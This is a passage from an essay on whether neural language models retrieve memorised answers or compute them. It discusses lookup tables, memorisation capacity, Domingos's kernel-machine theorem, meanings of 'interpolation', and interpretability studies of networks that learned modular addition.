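The essay gives a reason to doubt that Davies has escaped the problem, which is that a cleverer arrangement of nutrients might imitate revision too. But a device that rewrote the other nine cells whenever one changed would have to turn "John is happy" into "Bill is happy" and "John is bald" into "Bill is bald", so it would need to separate what the name contributes from what the predicate contributes. The speaker would then have a reusable entry for the name inside the device. Revision therefore looks like a better test than the essay allows, though no single pattern is conclusive.

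(Evans didn't think that such a speaker believes the 20 entries, or even has the concepts needed to state them, and the essay denies that they are knowledge of any kind. That is a dispute about the word "knowledge". Both sides can accept that the two speakers have different causal structures.)

These tests carry over to neural networks fairly directly. Ablation, which means removing a component, corresponds to injury. If removing one component makes a network fail on every sentence about John, those sentences depend on something in common, though it might only be the equivalent of a supply line, such as a component that scales up the activity of a group of others. To test revision, researchers can overwrite the network's internal numbers for "John" with its numbers for "Harry". If all ten sentences then come out as the corresponding claims about Harry, including some that were never in the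 training data, a table of 100 entries is a poor explanation of the network's behavior.

### Can training cover the unit rules?

Hu and colleagues (2024), who study how language models do arithmetic, propose that a system follows rules if its unit rules are finite in number and a reasonable training set can cover them.

A small set of examples can cover every rule of column addition. Three hundred random ten-digit sums contain 3,000 column steps, about 15 for each of the 200 unit rules, so they will almost certainly include every rule while leaving nearly all of the 10²⁰ possible sums unseen. In Evans's language, ten sentences that each use a different name and a different predicate cover all 20 words and leave 90 sentences for testing, provided the learner can tell which word is which. In a lookup table, each problem is a separate unit, so the examples would have to include every problem.

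The criterion shows that a set of rules can be learned from a given amount of data, but not that a particular network has learned them. The same 300 sums would also be enough to fill a table with 300 entries, which is why Hu and colleagues went on to withhold training examples. The word "reasonable" is also vague. Twenty or 200 entries are clearly reasonable, but a company that trains on trillions of tokens might think a billion rules reasonable.

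The unit rules of column addition also form a small lookup table. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81 step by step, using products such as 7 × 8 that she knows by heart. If she had memorised every product of numbers up to three digits, she could look up the whole answer instead of working it out. That would take a million entries, compared with 100 for the times table.

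Breaking a procedure into smaller steps doesn't get rid of the tables. A computer that adds in binary needs only eight unit rules, one for each combination of two binary digits with or without a carry, but someone could write those as a table too. Every procedure ends in steps that it doesn't break down further, so a defender of the retrieval view can always find something that looks like an entry. As with the pupil's long division, that doesn't make the complete answer an entry.

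We can also make the entries larger gradually. Suppose someone adds in blocks of k digits instead of single digits. Each block has 10²ᵏ possible pairs, each with or without an incoming carry, so the method needs 2 × 10²ᵏ unit rules. That gives 200 rules for single digits, 20,000 for blocks of two and 2 million for blocks of three. Someone adding ten-digit numbers in blocks of five needs 20 billion rules and only two steps. Blocks of ten need only one step with no incoming carry, so the method has become the lookup table with 10²⁰ entries.

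Language models may well use blocks larger than a digit, because they process numbers as tokens that often contain several digits. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that GPT-3 represents 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this explains much of the trouble that models have had with long sums. A network that processes numbers this way has to learn unit rules for pieces of different sizes, and its training data may contain very few examples of some of those rules.

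### Fuzzy and compressed tables

A probabilistic lookup table has much the same limitation as an exact one. If it gives three possible replies to each remark, with odds, it still needs an entry for that remark. Defenders of the approximate retrieval view therefore gain little by objecting that all this concerns exact tables and that language models are inexact ones.

A fuzzy table is more promising because it accepts inputs that match no entry exactly. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a translator that files English words by their pairs of adjacent letters. It stores "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*. Given "kitty", which is not in the table, it finds that "ki", "it" and "tt" also occur in "kitten" and correctly answers *chaton*.

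Yetman's response is that the stored letter patterns are representations of features of the input, so the fuzzy table is one way of processing representations and not an alternative to it. This works against his own target, the claim that language models have no representations. It doesn't work against Kambhampati, who can agree that a model represents its inputs and say that it uses the representations to find what to recall. The fuzzy translator really does retrieve. Its limitation is on the output side, since it can accept a new word but can only return a translation that it has stored. Column addition returned 834 without ever having stored it as the answer to anything. (A system that blends several stored answers can return something new as well, and that makes it a much harder case than the translator.)

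The writer Ted Chiang has compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a copy that saves space by losing detail. Yetman accepts the comparison, since a system that predicts text as well as possible also compresses it as well as possible. But "compressed table" can describe two different things. An ordinary zip file unpacks into the original table, and someone then looks up the entry. A table of sums can also be replaced by something much shorter, a program that adds. If the program works out one entry on request without unpacking the others, it is adding the two numbers, and calling it a compressed table only restates the undisputed fact that its answers match the table's.

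### Are language models lookup tables?

Millière and Buckner suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that evidence has to overturn. They borrow this approach from research on animals, where psychologists try to rule out reflexes and simple conditioning before crediting an animal with thought. There is some reason to take the null hypothesis seriously, because earlier researchers had found that deep networks can learn random labels for millions of examples. No principle connects those examples with their labels, so the networks can only have memorised them.

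They conclude that language models are more than Block's machine, because models can also blend patterns from their training data flexibly and produce new text. They compare this with an old empiricist idea that flexible copying from experience might be enough for creativity. This blending is a good reason to reject the lookup table as a description of language models. But Kambhampati also describes models as mixing and matching what they learned, so he could accept almost all of this account.

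Yetman presents experiments by Li and colleagues (2023) that directly test whether a network relies on a lookup table. They trained a network on millions of games of Othello, given only as lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board. It then continued games with legal moves 99.99% of the time. To check whether it had memorised sequences, they trained it again with a quarter of the tree of possible games missing, and tested it on games from the whole tree. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, even though a lookup table could not have had entries for many of those games. This is strong evidence against a lookup table in this network, but the network was trained only on Othello, and its scores alone don't show what it did instead.

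The other experiment used a language model trained on ordinary text. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed it sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when they paired codes and names at random. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the colours kept their relative positions. The model scored 36%. It can't have been recalling familiar pairs, because the rotation had changed them all. Still, it was wrong about two times in three, and rough information about which colours are close together might be enough for that score.

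Yetman concludes that language models don't always use lookup tables, though he accepts that they sometimes do. That seems right, and behaviour alone can't establish much more. He illustrates this limit with a driver called Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she gets there, she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right. To find out which, someone has to look at what she is doing along the way, and in a network that means examining its internal states.

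### How much a model can memorise

Recent measurements allow a more direct comparison between tables and models. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, using sequences of random tokens for some of the training. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added data, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per weight for facts such as the birthdays and employers of invented people, when the training text repeated each fact often enough.

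We can use these figures to estimate how large a model would have to be to store addition as separate facts. There are 100 million sums of two four-digit numbers, and each takes about 14 bits to write down. At 3.6 bits per weight, storing them all takes about 400 million weights, which a modest model has. Five-digit sums take nearly 50 billion weights, six-digit sums almost 6 trillion, and ten-digit sums around 10²¹.

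The training data also become too small to cover every sum at about the same point. At ten tokens a sum, writing out every six-digit sum once would take 10 trillion tokens, which is as much text as developers use to train many large models. So a model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers it has never seen isn't using a table of sums, though a model that adds only three-digit numbers might be.

The same measurements also leave retrieval possible for some tasks. If the figure of 3.6 bits per weight holds for models far larger than those Morris and colleagues tested, a model with a trillion weights could store about 450 gigabytes, enough to hold short answers to many everyday questions. Yetman cites evidence that larger models memorise more of their training text, especially passages that occur often. The argument that a model is too small to store every answer is decisive for tasks with astronomically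 many possible inputs, such as long sums, but much weaker for questions about history or manners.

Morris and colleagues also observed that models trained on ordinary text memorised until they reached their storage capacity. With still more data, the models memorised less about particular passages and became better at predicting new ones. So limited capacity seems to lead models to learn patterns that apply to many examples, though such patterns aren't necessarily procedures.

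### Scoring systems by outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes to turn the contrast into a number. The score of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs S can produce in response to different inputs, and C(S) is the length in bits of a full description of S. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. For a network, C(S) is the total size of its weights.

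Choi cares less about the score than about how it changes as the task grows. He counts a system as memorising if its description has to grow with the number of its outputs, and as knowing the task if the description stays fixed while the outputs increase without limit. He gives a score of around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ to a version of Block's machine that covers 100-word conversations.

Addition shows the same contrast. Suppose that column addition takes 2,000 bits to describe, with about half for its unit rules and half for the instructions. If we count one output for each pair of numbers, as Choi does for an adding circuit, the scores come out as follows:

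| Digits in each number | Score of a lookup table | Score of column addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.03 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.3 |

The table does better than column addition on one-digit numbers, scoring 0.016 against 0.003, but does worse on numbers with two or more digits. A single score is therefore not very informative, because only the trend across lengths shows which method can handle longer numbers.

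Choi's definition would be too strict as a test for retrieval, as adding circuits show. An engineer can build a circuit that adds numbers of n binary digits from n copies of a small unit, one for each column. The circuit stores no sums and uses the same gates for every pair of numbers that fits. Doubling the width, however, takes about twice as many gates, so the score stays level instead of rising, and Choi says that the circuit computes addition without knowing it. That may be a defensible use of "know", but the circuit grows in proportion to n, while a lookup table grows as 2²ⁿ. The circuit meets the definition of reusable computation, which requires the same parts to serve many inputs.

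This matters for language models because a network has a fixed number of layers and might use different components for different columns of a sum. Such a network could add correctly up to some length and fail on longer sums. Choi's strictest category would exclude it, but its failures wouldn't show that it had looked up the answers it got right.

Choi also argues that any finite rulebook able to answer questions in Chinese must contain a method for arithmetic, because there are infinitely many sums to ask about and a finite book can't list them all. This argument is valid only if the questions have no maximum length. Block's judge has only an hour, so there are only finitely many sums the judge could ask about. The conclusion still holds for a real rulebook, because even the finite list would be far too long to print.

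### A difference of kind or of degree?

For sums of a fixed length, lookup tables and procedures differ in degree. Someone adding ten-digit numbers can work in blocks of one, two, five or ten digits. As the blocks get larger, the method changes gradually from ten steps using 200 small facts to one step using 10²⁰ large facts, with no obvious boundary between retrieval and computation.

But once the length can vary, a full lookup table differs in kind from a method with a fixed block size. Such a method can add numbers of any length with the rules it already has, even if its blocks are wastefully large. A table for ten-digit numbers has no entry for an eleven-digit number, and extending it by one digit makes it a hundred times larger. Aaronson argues that differences in growth like this are so vast that we should treat them as differences in quality. He compares them to the difference between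 reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, even though both are finite tasks.

Real networks are finite and make mistakes, so none has the unlimited range of column addition on paper. They can also mix methods. A model might recall 12 × 12 as a single fact, add short numbers in three-digit blocks and fail on anything over fifty digits. It is therefore useful to find out, for each skill, how much of the problem a single stored entry covers. A model that reliably adds forty-digit numbers may well retrieve 7 + 5 = 12, but its weights have no room for a table of all forty-digit sums.

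## Nearest-neighbour interpolation and the kernel theorem

A program that blends stored answers can return an answer it never stored, which a lookup table can't do. Suppose a program has stored two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), each an input followed by its correct answer. Given the input 1.5, which is equally close to both stored inputs, it averages their answers and returns 3. Given 1.2, which is closer to 1, it weights the first answer by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, and returns 2.4. If the examples come from a rule that doubles every input, both results are correct.

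This is nearest-neighbour interpolation. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result lies between the smallest and largest of the blended answers. Given the input 100, the program can't return more than 4, although the doubling rule gives 200.

Few people would object to calling this retrieval, and it fits Kambhampati's talk of mixing and matching much better than a lookup table does. If trained networks did something similar, the compilation reply would have a mathematical basis. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued that they do, and proved a theorem to support this.

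### Kernel machines

A kernel machine is a model whose output is a weighted sum, over training examples, of each example's similarity to the input:

y = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here x is the new input, xᵢ is the ith training input, and K is the kernel, the function that measures how similar two inputs are. Each training example has its own coefficient aᵢ, and b is a constant offset. (Some kernel machines also apply a final function to the result.)

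The coefficients can be negative and needn't add up to 1, so a kernel machine can return answers outside the range of those in its examples. How it behaves far from its examples depends on the kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs one unit apart and practically 0 for inputs 98 units apart. If a machine with this kernel has examples at 1 and 2, it returns practically its offset b for an input of 100.

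Another standard kernel multiplies the two inputs, K(x, x′) = xx′. By this measure the similarity of 100 to 2 is 200, while the similarity of 2 to itself is 4. High "similarity" in this technical sense doesn't have to mean that two inputs are alike.

### Domingos's theorem

Domingos's kernel compares gradients. The gradient of a model's output for x, written ∇y(x), is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the output would change if that weight rose slightly. To compare two inputs, we multiply the matching entries of their gradients and add up the results. Domingos calls this the tangent kernel:

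Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′)

The subscript t is there because the gradients depend on the weights, which change during training. The tangent kernel is large when a small weight change that raises the output for x′ would also raise it for x. The path kernel adds up the tangent kernel over the whole of training:

K(x, x′) = ∫ Kₜ(x, x′) dt

The theorem applies to any model whose output is a differentiable function of its weights, whatever its architecture. If gradient descent trains such a model on a loss L that adds up the errors on the separate examples, then as the step size shrinks to zero, the trained model's output approaches

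y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where b is the output of the untrained model for x. Each aᵢ is an average over training of −L′ᵢ, where L′ᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with the model's output for example i. The average gives more weight to moments when the tangent kernel between x and xᵢ was large.

The proof uses little more than the chain rule.

1. With very small steps, the weights move smoothly at the rate dw/dt = −∇L.
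2. By the chain rule, the output for x changes at the rate dy(x)/dt = ∇y(x) · dw/dt = −∇y(x) · ∇L.
3. Each example affects the loss only through the model's output for that example, so the chain rule also gives ∇L = Σ L′ᵢ ∇y(xᵢ). Substituting this into the previous line gives dy(x)/dt = −Σ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ).
4. Adding up these changes over training gives y(x) = y₀(x) − Σ ∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, where y₀ is the untrained model.
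5. Multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) puts the sum into the form of a kernel machine.

By the same reasoning, the total change in the weights during training is −Σ ∫ L′ᵢ ∇y(xᵢ) dt, a sum with one term for each example. Domingos therefore describes the weights of a deep network as a superposition of the training examples, each represented by its gradient. On his account, applying the network to a new input amounts to matching it against all the stored examples at once.

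He describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction", and the theorem leads him to doubt the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data. He thinks the theorem also helps explain why networks sometimes replay whole training examples, and why they can fail quickly as inputs move away from those examples.

The kernel theorem is the strongest formal support for the compilation reply. It applies even to a circuit that adds numbers, if gradient descent produced the circuit. A defender of the reply could therefore accept every finding about the circuit and still say that the network's output is a weighted sum over its training examples.

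### A line through two points

We can test this reading on a model with a single weight, y = wx. Training starts from w = 0 and uses the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with half the squared error as the loss:

L = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²

The gradient of this loss is 5(w − 2), so under gradient descent with very small steps the weight rises from 0 towards 2 as w(t) = 2 − 2e⁻⁵ᵗ. The gradient of the output wx is just x, which makes the tangent kernel xxᵢ throughout training. For the two examples, −L′ᵢ starts at 2 and 4 and shrinks at the same rate as the error, so over the whole of training it adds up to 2/5 and 4/5. The contributions to the prediction at x = 100 are

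from (1, 2): 2/5 × (100 × 1) = 40

from (2, 4): 4/5 × (100 × 2) = 160

They add up to 200, which is exactly right, even though the nearest example is 98 units away. Domingos points out that for linear models the path kernel reduces to this multiplication of inputs. His remark about failure far from the data fits kernels that fade with distance, such as the Gaussian, but the theorem doesn't imply that a network's kernel must fade with distance.

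The trained model never works out the 40 or the 160. It stores the number 2 and multiplies. The split between the examples isn't even a fact about the finished model, since other training histories lead to the same weight and divide the prediction differently:

| Training history | Untrained model | From (1, 2) | From (2, 4) | Prediction at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at w = 0, train on both examples | 0 | 40 | 160 | 200 |
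| Start at w = 0, finish (1, 2) before using (2, 4) | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Start at w = 0, finish (2, 4) before using (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Start at w = 1, train on both examples | 100 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Start at w = 2, train on both examples | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Because all five programs are identical when training ends, they all get the answer in the same way. The sum is different for each program, so it does not describe how the model gets its answer.

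Similarly, a bank balance equals the opening balance plus every deposit minus every withdrawal, but a cash machine reads only the balance.

The sum describes the running program even less well when the network has many layers. The tangent kernel changes as the weights move, so to evaluate the sum we need the gradient for the new input at every set of weights the network passed through during training. The finished network has only its last set of weights, so it can't be carrying out the comparison that the theorem describes, even though it returns the same number. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) uses a related decomposition, in which each training step adds an adjustment to the network's initially random prediction, and presents it as a tool for analysing how networks learn.

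Domingos partly anticipates this when he says that a network no longer has to store and match the examples separately, because the weights hold them all in superposition, and that storage and matching time don't grow with the number of examples. But a weight of 2 is a superposition of the two examples only in the sense that their contributions, 0.4 and 1.6, add up to it. Contributions of 1 and 1 would give the same weight. Domingos has shown that the examples jointly caused the weight, but not that the model still has them to match against.

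### When are two inputs similar?

The comparison with kernel machines is also looser than the formula suggests. In an ordinary kernel machine, b and each aᵢ are fixed numbers, but in Domingos's theorem they generally depend on the input x, as he acknowledges. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) remarks that the result "can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine". In his seminar slides, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, Domingos replies that the coefficients depend on x "but only through kernels".

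The reply is correct about the coefficients, but the offset is the untrained network's output for x, which doesn't come from a kernel. If the coefficients and offset can vary with the input, the formula fits any function f, because we can set every aᵢ to 0 and b to f(x). Domingos's theorem isn't trivial, because the training history fixes both the coefficients and the offset. But it restricts only how training changed the output, not how the trained network computes that output.

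Three small models show how much the kernel theorem leaves open. All three start with their weights at 0 and train on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4).

| Model | When the tangent kernel is large | Output at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate weight for every possible input | Only when the inputs are identical | 0 |
| A weight for each small region of inputs | When the inputs are close together | 0 |
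| One weight that multiplies the input | When both inputs are large numbers | 200 |

The first model is a lookup table, the second behaves much like nearest-neighbour interpolation, and the third applies a rule. The theorem is true of all three, so we can't use it to determine which one a language model resembles.

The kernel itself is more informative. The tangent kernel between two inputs is high when their outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. In the lookup table, no two inputs share a weight. The line uses one weight for every input, so training it on (2, 4) alone would make its output correct for every number. A high kernel value between inputs that look nothing alike may therefore be a sign of reusable computation, but it isn't proof, since the inputs might share only something trivial, such as a constant that the network adds to every output.

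Domingos acknowledges that gradients can group inputs that are far apart. The peaks of a sine wave, for example, can all be close in gradient space however far apart they lie along the axis. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, show how such groupings develop. They trained a network to separate points on a circle from points in a disk inside it. For several test points, they found the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance and by the tangent kernel. The neighbours by ordinary distance were a mixture of both classes, while those by the tangent kernel came to share the test point's class as training went on.

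The network had to learn to separate the classes before its kernel could group them properly. Explaining its success as "comparison with similar examples" therefore at least partly reverses cause and effect, because what counts as similar depends on what the network has already learned.

### The network that learned running parity

In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) tested Domingos's reading on tasks with a known, exact method. They largely agree with him.

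The task was running parity. The network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must report, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Given 0100100, it should return 0111000. If the 1s mark the edges of an object along one row of an image, the output fills in the cells between them.

Remembered strings are little help here because two strings that differ in only two places can have very different correct outputs. Moving a 1 a long way along the string reverses every output between its old and new positions.

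Courtois and colleagues designed a network that could express the rule. It combines two bits u and v using the identity

(u + v) mod 2 = max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

and then combines the results in pairs until it has covered the string. They trained it on 10,000 strings of 128 bits, each containing exactly ten 1s. There are more than 10¹⁴ such strings. They then tested it on 100,000 strings containing twenty 1s, each of which differs from every training string in at least ten places. The error was about 10⁻⁷, and Courtois and colleagues concluded that the network had "learned the correct algorithm".

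This result was fragile. The rule needs a network only two channels wide, but networks with fewer than eight channels never learned it unless their weights started very close to the solution. Enlarging the filter in one layer stopped training from converging at any width. A bigger network with extra layers converged to something that only resembled the rule. After training on strings with ten 1s, its error was about 10⁻⁴ on strings with four, 10⁻³ on strings with ten and 10⁻² on strings with twenty.

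They also trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on 10,000 examples to fill in two-dimensional outlines. Its output overlapped with the correct shape by 99.8%, and it handled some tricky outlines that were not in its training data. The overlap fell to 51% on an even more complicated shape, which the parity rule would have filled perfectly.

Courtois and colleagues conclude that a network learns only from similarity and that nothing can guarantee perfect extrapolation. Their experiments support the second claim. The first doesn't follow, because the same theorem applies to the network that found the rule and to the networks that didn't. If being a weighted sum over training examples explains why the U-Net failed, the parity network should have failed too.

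(Strictly, their version of the theorem assumes smooth networks and plain gradient descent. The parity network's max function has a kink, and the U-Net used a more elaborate optimiser. But closing these gaps would only extend the theorem to more networks, successful and unsuccessful alike.)

The parity network received only input-output pairs, but its designers had chosen an architecture that suited the rule, and a small change to that architecture stopped the network from learning it. Domingos himself says that the architecture builds knowledge of the target into the kernel. That makes it harder to say that the training data alone supplied the algorithm.

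### Kernel machines that learn a rule

Even a genuine kernel machine can learn a rule. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes experiments on clock arithmetic with recursive feature machines, which contain no neural network and don't use gradient descent. The method fits a kernel machine, measures which combinations of input features most affect its output, adjusts the kernel to emphasise them, and repeats. Accuracy on sums left out of training went from near zero to perfect. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes a proof that the features these machines learn implement a multiplication algorithm built from waves, similar to one researchers had found in a neural network.

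*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that kernel machines with a fixed kernel need examples of a constant fraction of all possible sums to learn clock addition, however large the clock. It also shows that some networks whose kernel changes during training need far fewer. Domingos's theorem covers both types of network, so calling them all kernel machines hides the difference that determines whether they learn to add.

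### Exact and more general versions

Domingos's proof needs infinitely small training steps. Courtois and colleagues showed that with steps of ordinary size, the formula is exact for linear regression but otherwise has an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) then removed the error for classifiers. In each step, the weights move along a straight line whose direction depends on the training examples' gradients at the start of that step. The paper therefore holds those gradients fixed and averages the new input's gradient along the line. Adding up the steps gives the network's exact output.

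Their version is also closer to an ordinary kernel machine. With the usual loss for classification, the coefficients no longer depend on the input. The offset is also constant if the untrained network gives every input the same output, which they ensure by setting its last layer's weights to 0. So the objection that Domingos's formula isn't really a kernel machine doesn't apply to these classifiers.

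The objection about training history still applies. To reproduce the predictions of a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues saved its weights at every training step. For each step, they calculated the gradient for every training image and evaluated the new image's gradient at 200 points within the step. With only one point per step, the match was poor. The network itself needs one pass through its layers to make a prediction. For a language model, every predicted token in the training text is an example, so the sum over examples would have trillions of terms.

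With the coefficients fixed, nearly all the information is in the kernel, and the kernels that Bell and colleagues found don't look like comparison with similar cases. An example's contribution wasn't proportional to its distance from the new input. In most directions, the model became more confident as inputs moved away from the training data. Most contributions, they report, measured "an overall change in the network's internal representation". They take this to support the idea that a network mostly uses a broad mass of data to learn a transformation of its inputs, then does something trivial with the result. These were small networks on easy tasks, but if larger ones are similar, even an exact kernel formula counts against the idea that a network retrieves particular remembered examples.

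More recent work extends or applies the theorem. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses a version of the path kernel to put an upper limit on a trained network's error on new data. Guo, He and Morel's paper extends the formula to training on random batches of examples and to several common optimisers, including Adam. Their results hold for the average over many training runs, up to an error that shrinks with the step size, and require smooth networks. Their follow-up, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026), adds corrections for the curvature of the loss and for the randomness of the batches.

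In the first of these papers, Guo and colleagues write that predictions come from "kernel-weighted retrieval and aggregation" of stored features. This is about as close as the mathematical literature gets to the compilation reply. But they call this retrieval because the prediction is a weighted sum, and by that standard computing y = 2x also counts as retrieval.

They do have evidence that similarity to the training data matters. A network they trained on handwritten digits and tested on printed ones did better on the digits whose gradients resembled those of the training images. Another of their experiments shows that the training data alone don't determine where a network fails. They trained a network with six neurons on points from the line y = 2x + 1, with inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each neuron switches on above a certain threshold. When all the thresholds started at 1, the error on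 test inputs fell steadily. When they used the same points but started one neuron's threshold at 2, just beyond the data, that neuron stayed off throughout training, so its weights never improved. It then switched on for larger inputs and spoiled the predictions.

### Four meanings of "interpolation"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "interpolation", which researchers use in at least four ways. These uses differ in how they treat the line y = 2x at the input 100.

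| What "interpolation" can mean | Does y = 2x interpolate at 100? |
|---|---|
| The program blends the answers of the nearest stored cases | No, it multiplies by 2 |
| We can write the output as a weighted sum over the training examples | Yes, 40 + 160 |
| The model fits all its training examples exactly | Yes |
| The new input lies among the training inputs | No, they are 1 and 2 |

Only the first meaning of "interpolate" describes how a program gets its answer, so only that meaning is relevant to retrieval. A proof that networks interpolate in the second or third sense doesn't show that they blend remembered answers.

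The last meaning has caused its own dispute. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines it precisely using the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the smallest training input to the largest. A new input counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

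They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions new inputs almost never fall inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of training points needed for a new point to fall inside is roughly 2^(d/2)/d, or about a thousand for 30 dimensions and 10 trillion for 100. They also tested images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using the internal numbers of a trained network. With 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images were inside the hull, but with 30 only 1% were. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) also found that test images lie outside the hull, both as raw pixels and in networks' internal representations.

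Networks that routinely extrapolate could still be retrieving, since a program that copies the answer of the nearest stored example will do so whether the new input is inside or outside the hull. With strings of 0s and 1s, the definition makes every new input a case of extrapolation. Where the new string has a 0, every string in the average must also have a 0, and the same goes for the 1s, so only the string itself can average to it. The same is true of text if each token is coded as a list of 0s with a single 1. A fuzzy lookup table that matches a new sentence to an old one would therefore count as extrapolating.

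Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) challenges the result on different grounds in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. The last hidden layer of the image classifiers he studied had 128 numbers, but he could compress these to eight or even four without losing accuracy. Most test images were inside the hull in this compressed space. He also found that an image's closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than whether it was inside the hull, and that this effect was stronger in better models.

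Nearest-neighbour interpolation would produce his finding about closeness, but we would also expect it from a network that has learned a transformation of images and has had less training on unusual ones. Measuring an image's distance from the training data can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have to look at what the network does with the image.

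## What trained networks have been found to compute

Researchers have studied the inner workings of networks most thoroughly on small tasks with a known correct method. The evidence for a learned algorithm is clearest in clock arithmetic, messier in a network that tracks variables through short programs, and most disputed for ordinary sums in language models. In each case we can ask whether the weights could store a table of answers, whether different inputs use the same internal parts, and how far the mechanism works beyond the training examples.

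### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the other 8,900 or so. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6. By the end of training, the network got nearly all the unseen sums right.

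To do this, the network places the numbers around several circles. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. It adds two numbers by combining their cosines and sines. If x and y are the two angles, then

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

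and adds up the scores from all the circles. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is 0 or a whole number of turns, which happens on every circle if c is the right answer.

A clock with seven hours is small enough to work through by hand. Take a = 5 and b = 4, so the answer should be 9 − 7 = 2. On circle 1 the numbers are 51.4° apart, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The two identities give −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 102.9°, and that is where 2 sits. The scores are:

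| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Circle 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The number 2 scores highest on both circles, but the runners-up differ, so adding the scores increases the lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the runner-up would score 0.998, and a little noise could put it first. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

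### What the ablations show

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues split the network's output scores into waves of every possible frequency and deleted some of them. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies made the network's predictions much worse, while deleting everything except those five cut its already tiny error by 70%. They also found ten directions in the network's internal activity, a cosine and a sine for each circle, from which the last layer computes the answer. The network did worse than random guessing when they removed those ten directions, and its error halved when they removed everything else.

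The improvements are stronger evidence than the damage. Removing a part can stop a network from working even if that part doesn't do the computation, just as removing a calculator's battery stops it adding. It's much harder to explain why a network would get better after losing everything that is irrelevant under a theory, unless the theory is right about which parts do the computation.

Ablation says less about how those parts work together. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that only some networks add angles, a method they called the Clock. Others use what they called the Pizza, which averages the two numbers' points on the circle and gets a point inside it. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. For modulus p, the score becomes

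|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

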